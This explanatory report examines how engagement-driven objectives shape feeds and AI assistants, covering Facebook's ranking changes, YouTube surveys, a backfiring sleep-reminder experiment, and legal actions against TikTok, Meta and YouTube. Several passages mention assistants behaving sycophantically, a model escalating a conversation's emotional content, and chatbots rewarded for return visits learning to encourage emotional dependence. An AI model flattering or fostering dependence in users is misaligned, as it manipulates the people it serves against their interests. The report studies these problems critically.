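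In its May 2025 account, OpenAI kept training signals fairly distinct from release tests. The training signals it listed include correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval, but not how users fare later. The list isn't exhaustive, and the company's practice may have changed since. The sycophancy tests it announced are part of the release process. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the process.

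The other developers' published work on these costs is mostly research on users. Anthropic looked for risks to users' agency in its study of Claude. Google DeepMind's five-day trial measured closeness, reliance on the assistant's suggestions and regret about sharing personal information. Neither study describes training a released assistant with a term for these costs.

Developers can use such research to change an assistant's behaviour without retraining it. Before their main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this and ran further pilots to check that the change had worked. A company could do the same for a commercial assistant within days, but the reward used to train the model would stay the same, so the next round of training could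 bring the problem back.

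## What happened when companies tried, and what would make them do more?

Companies that run feeds began adjusting their objectives years before developers of assistants faced the same problem. Outsiders know the results mainly from company announcements and from internal documents that employees leaked to the press, and the two often differ.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. The company cited research that linked active contact with friends to better well-being. It also accepted some drop in use. Zuckerberg told investors that changes in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

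Facebook then needed a way to measure meaningful interaction. Its points system, which the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021 from leaked documents, gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and thirty for a substantial comment. A comment earned the same number of points whether it was friendly or hostile.

According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had moved towards negative messages because attacks now reached more people. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions. The documents also suggest that Facebook made the change partly because managers were worried about a fall in comments and reshares. The new objective was still engagement, with more weight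 on the kinds that were declining.

Facebook made two later corrections in 2020. It reduced the weight on predicted reshares for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend this to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, as the points system defined them. Facebook also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. The company had feared for years that reducing harmful content would also reduce use, but the *Washington Post* reported from the documents that after this change people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

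The leaked findings are more credible than a press release because the staff who wrote them weren't trying to impress the public. But they are only part of a larger record, and outsiders can't rerun the tests.

### Surveys at Facebook and YouTube

In 2019, Facebook said it was asking users whether particular posts were worth their time, and that it would rank posts higher if it predicted users would say yes. It published no evaluation of how this affected users.

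In November 2020, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had asked people whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and ranked posts lower when it predicted a "bad" rating. People saw fewer of these posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company settled on a weaker version, with the penalty set low enough that visits did not fall.

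YouTube changed its objective twice. In 2012, it began ranking videos by watch time instead of views, and it says that views immediately fell by 20 percent. It later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what YouTube calls "valued watch time". Most viewings go unrated, so a model predicts their ratings. This account comes from YouTube, and in 2020 Stray found no public evaluation of the surveys.

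*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) summarises a workshop where people who had worked on such systems shared what they had learned. The 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours refining 20 propositions drafted in advance.

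They agreed that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back, and that adding users' survey answers and measures of quality can keep even more of them. They also reported that ranking changes can reduce bad experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary test to detect. Cunningham and colleagues see "much unrealized potential" in using survey answers and quality measures, for both companies and society.

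This is useful testimony from people with hands-on experience, but people who spend a day discussing alternatives to engagement probably favor those alternatives. The main benefit they could document was retention, which can also come from compulsive use.

### A reminder to sleep that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines one platform's well-being campaign in much more detail. It analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps, where a typical user spends 1.8 hours a day and receives about 400 videos.

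The platform had 28 celebrities record clips of less than 30 seconds, in which they told viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it promoted these clips to a random tenth of its users between 1 and 5 a.m. For those users, the ranking formula became:

score of a reminder clip = usual score + b

The platform chose the bonus, b, and kept it secret. It removed the bonus once a user had received one clip, so the campaign changed at most one video in a user's feed. Even with the bonus, a clip had to outrank other videos to be shown. About 18.5 percent of the promoted group received one, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group.

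Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from each group during the campaign week:

| | Whole promoted group | People who received a clip because of the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +93% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.5% |
| Time watching videos | +2.71% | +16.8% |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The right-hand column is calculated as if the whole difference between the groups came from the 16 percent of people whom the promotion reached. Averaged over everyone in the promoted group, the increase in total use was about two minutes a day.

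The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks.

### Why did it backfire?

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Suppose a woman would enjoy videos about celebrities, but the system has underestimated her interest and rarely shows her any. Her behaviour doesn't correct the estimate because she sees so few of these videos, and small hints of interest aren't enough to trigger an update. Then the promotion puts a famous actor in her feed at 2 a.m. and she watches to the end. The system now has evidence that it would not have collected without the promotion, and it keeps using that evidence after the bonus ends.

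Several results fit this explanation. In the promoted group, the mix of recommended videos changed and stayed that way for eight weeks. Games, anime and sport made up more of the mix, while books, cars and farming made up less. The categories that grew most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw more often. There was no effect on live streams, which the video ranking doesn't control, or on people who never opened the app after 1 a.m.

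People also became more likely to watch the videos the system recommended in nearly all categories. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had gotten better at choosing videos within each category. An advertisement for celebrities would instead have raised interest mainly in related subjects.

Other results fit less well, and the reason for the increase in use is much less certain than the increase itself. In the weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 percent of its earlier level, compared with 3.9 percent for game videos. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos beforehand. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. If people who stay up late tend to watch games at that hour, some of the change in their feeds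 may be a result of late nights instead of a cause. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the clips may also have made people feel warmer towards the app in general.

Nobody measured sleep, mood or regret. People who had no reason to get up early may have enjoyed some of the extra viewing. But the campaign failed at its goal of reducing late-night use.

If the proposed mechanism is right, the measure failed because the platform added it without changing the system's objective. The bonus affected one clip, while the rest of the system still selected whatever kept people watching and used their responses to a request to stop to keep them watching longer. If the objective had included a penalty for use after 1 a.m., the system would have used the same data differently, because a clip that led to another hour of viewing would have lowered its score. The experiment didn't test such a penalty.

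It does show how easily a company could misjudge a campaign like this. Judged by how many people saw the clips and how many watched to the end, the campaign would have looked like a success. Luo and colleagues even suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover users' hidden tastes, though they recognise that this would raise engagement and conflict with the original campaign's purpose.

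### Losses arrive before gains

Companies usually test a ranking change for days or weeks. A fall in use shows up immediately, but any gain from users who trust the product and stay longer takes months to build up. The fate of Facebook's "bad for the world" model illustrates this problem.

Suppose a gentler feed reduces each person's use by 2 percent, but the share of users who leave each month falls from 3 percent to 2.8 percent. Ignoring new arrivals, the existing users' total use compares with the old feed like this:

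| Time since the change | Difference in total use |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | −1.9% |
| Three months | −1.4% |
| One year | +0.5% |
| Two years | +3.0% |

The gentler feed is better for the company in the long run, but it takes about 22 months to make up the usage it lost at first, so a manager with a quarterly target would cancel it.

In 2022, Meta's data scientists reported that sending people fewer Facebook notifications reduced visits at first, but that over a year both satisfaction and use of the app went up. This is the company's own account, and unwanted notifications are one of the easier harms to reduce, since they annoy people without giving them much in return. Pinterest's penalty for disappointing Pins also increased time spent. Both the business and its users can gain when a penalty removes things that people dislike immediately.

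A company that reduces use people enjoy at the time but regret later may not gain their loyalty, even after two years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users get no net benefit from the feed with the longest sessions, but they don't leave unless it gets worse.

### Traps for users and for companies

Competition may do little to help, because users who feel harmed by a platform may still not want to leave it on their own. In Bursztyn and colleagues' campus experiment, the average TikTok user would have had to be paid to quit alone, but would have paid to have everyone quit.

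This makes continued use a poor defence of a product. It also means that an ordinary cost term is incomplete if it counts only what each person loses from their own use, because it misses what they lose when their friends are all on the app. A company would have to estimate its product's effect on a whole campus and then accept a smaller network, even though the network's size keeps people from leaving.

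Companies can be caught in a similar way. Suppose two rival apps each earn 10. If both became less compulsive, each would earn 11, because people would tire of them less quickly. But if only one did, it would lose some users to its rival and earn 7, while the rival would earn 13. Each app earns more by staying compulsive whatever the other does, so both stay compulsive and earn 10.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes this argument, saying that teenagers who meet limits on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted too, but the argument has some support from the experiment in which people who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before.

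### What would a legal price have to do?

Law can change a company's incentives by making it pay for harm. Suppose an extra minute of viewing after midnight earns a company 0.4 cents and costs the viewer 1 cent in lost sleep. If the company had to pay 1 cent for each such minute, it would lose 0.6 cents and have a commercial reason to include the cost in its ranking formula. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax.

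The charge works because it rises with the harm. A company that shows 10 percent less harmful material pays 10 percent less. Penalties in real cases are cruder. A fixed sum punishes the company for past conduct, but once the company has agreed to pay, another minute of late-night use is as profitable as before, and the only remaining deterrent is the threat of another case.

That threat can be large. The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion. If ByteDance thought it had a 20 percent chance of being fined the maximum, the expected cost would be $2.2 billion. It would then have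 reason to make a change that cost $2 billion in lost advertising, but not one that cost $3 billion.

These were the main cases and proposals, with their latest known position by mid-November 2026:

| Case or proposal | Position | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| EU: TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Mostly features, plus an unspecified change to the recommender |
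| EU: TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Features and the signals used in ranking |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Both companies have appealed | Damages only |
| Meta's settlement with US states | Agreed in August 2026, subject to a judge's approval | Features for under-18s |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Notices and safety procedures |
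| Australian opt-out from algorithms | A parliamentary committee's proposal, November 2024 | An alternative feed for those who choose it |

### TikTok and the European Commission

The European Commission's February finding concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission believes that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them on "autopilot" and can lead to compulsive use. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that it also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, enforce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

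As part of its finding, the Commission said TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use in the required assessment of its own design's risks. Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană* lists two of these signs, the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Requiring a company by law to track such figures doesn't make it reduce them, but it removes one excuse for ignoring them.

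The European Commission's November finding dealt more directly with how TikTok ranks videos. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more people interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that the "not interested" button may not break this loop, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests. The Commission suggested relying more on stated preferences and disabling viewing time as a signal.

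An invented example shows what that could do. Suppose TikTok gave a video 0.1 points for each second it expected someone to watch, and subtracted 5 points times the chance that they would press "not interested":

| | Expected viewing | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme diet video | 30 seconds | 30% | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cookery video | 12 seconds | 2% | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | −0.1 |

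Removing viewing time puts the cookery video first instead of the diet video. This would be a change of objective, and no other case in the earlier table comes as close to one. But the Commission's wording would let a company stop using viewing time as evidence of someone's tastes while still rewarding the system for long sessions. The loop could also continue through likes, which the Commission names as another of its causes. And ignoring viewing time altogether would hide some good signs, such as a person watching a long lecture to the end without pressing a button.

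TikTok rejects both findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the company called the first "categorically false and entirely meritless" and told Reuters that the second misrepresents how its platform works. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri* reports that the investigation began more than two years earlier, and that in July the Commission also told Meta to change the "addictive" design of Facebook and Instagram. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that such cases need to produce binding design rules for every platform, because negotiating quick fixes with one company at a time won't be enough.

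### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people suing over psychological harm have focused on how the platforms are designed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). It was the first such case to reach trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

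A second trial ended during jury selection in November, when Snap settled with plaintiffs who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Meta, TikTok and YouTube also settled. So there is still only one Los Angeles verdict, and an appeal court may reverse it.

The sum in that verdict is trivial for companies of this size, but about 9,800 personal injury cases were pending against the four companies, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Settling them all at $2 million each, roughly the lowest settlement Bloomberg's anonymous sources described, would cost almost $20 billion, though many will presumably fail or settle for less. The verdict doesn't order either company to change its ranking, and a jury's finding about one person's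 injuries is not scientific evidence about the average user.

Meta's settlement with most US states requires it to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. The states had accused the company of designing the two apps to hook children and hiding what it knew, which Meta denies. Under the terms reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026), accounts of under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and silenced notifications during school hours. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also offer teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations.

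The agreement includes an unusual attempt to reduce the disadvantage a company faces if it acts before its rivals. Meta pays about $11.7 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if rival platforms sign comparable agreements. If they do, the night block grows to nine hours and the daily allowance falls to 60 minutes per app. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the conditional payment as a way to limit the harm to Meta if competitors don't follow. Neither payment depends on whether teenagers sleep better or use the apps less compulsively.

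Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the states' case, called the deal a significant milestone but objected that it "allows Meta to define harm". In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compares the two-hour limit to rationing cigarettes, because it doesn't change what users see during that time. He wants Meta to address the effects of its recommendations. Turning off autoplay and switching to a chronological feed remain optional.

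Béjar prefers the section on age checks because it includes measurement, targets and outside testing. For example, Meta's tools must not mistake more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. The published terms set no comparable target for lost sleep or unwanted use, although the independent auditor the settlement already provides for could supply one through a yearly survey of teenagers. Without such a target, Meta can comply and still train its feed to be as hard as possible to leave during the permitted two hours.

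### Opt-outs and companion chatbots

An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2024 that users be able to alter, reset or turn off the algorithms that personalise their feeds. The Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. An opt-out gives determined users an alternative, but it leaves the objective unchanged for everyone else. Since so few people ever adjust a control, nearly all users will probably keep the default, and a rule about the default would reach far more people.

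Rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have so far developed in the same way as those for feeds. California's law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a person. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. That clause would have restricted what operators could train a chatbot to do, whereas they can add reminders to a chatbot no matter how it was trained.

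In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers of human-like chatbots from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Few companies would write down such a goal, and an assistant rewarded for return visits can learn to encourage dependence even if nobody intended it. To enforce the rule, an inspector would need to see which signals the company used in training and how much weight each had.
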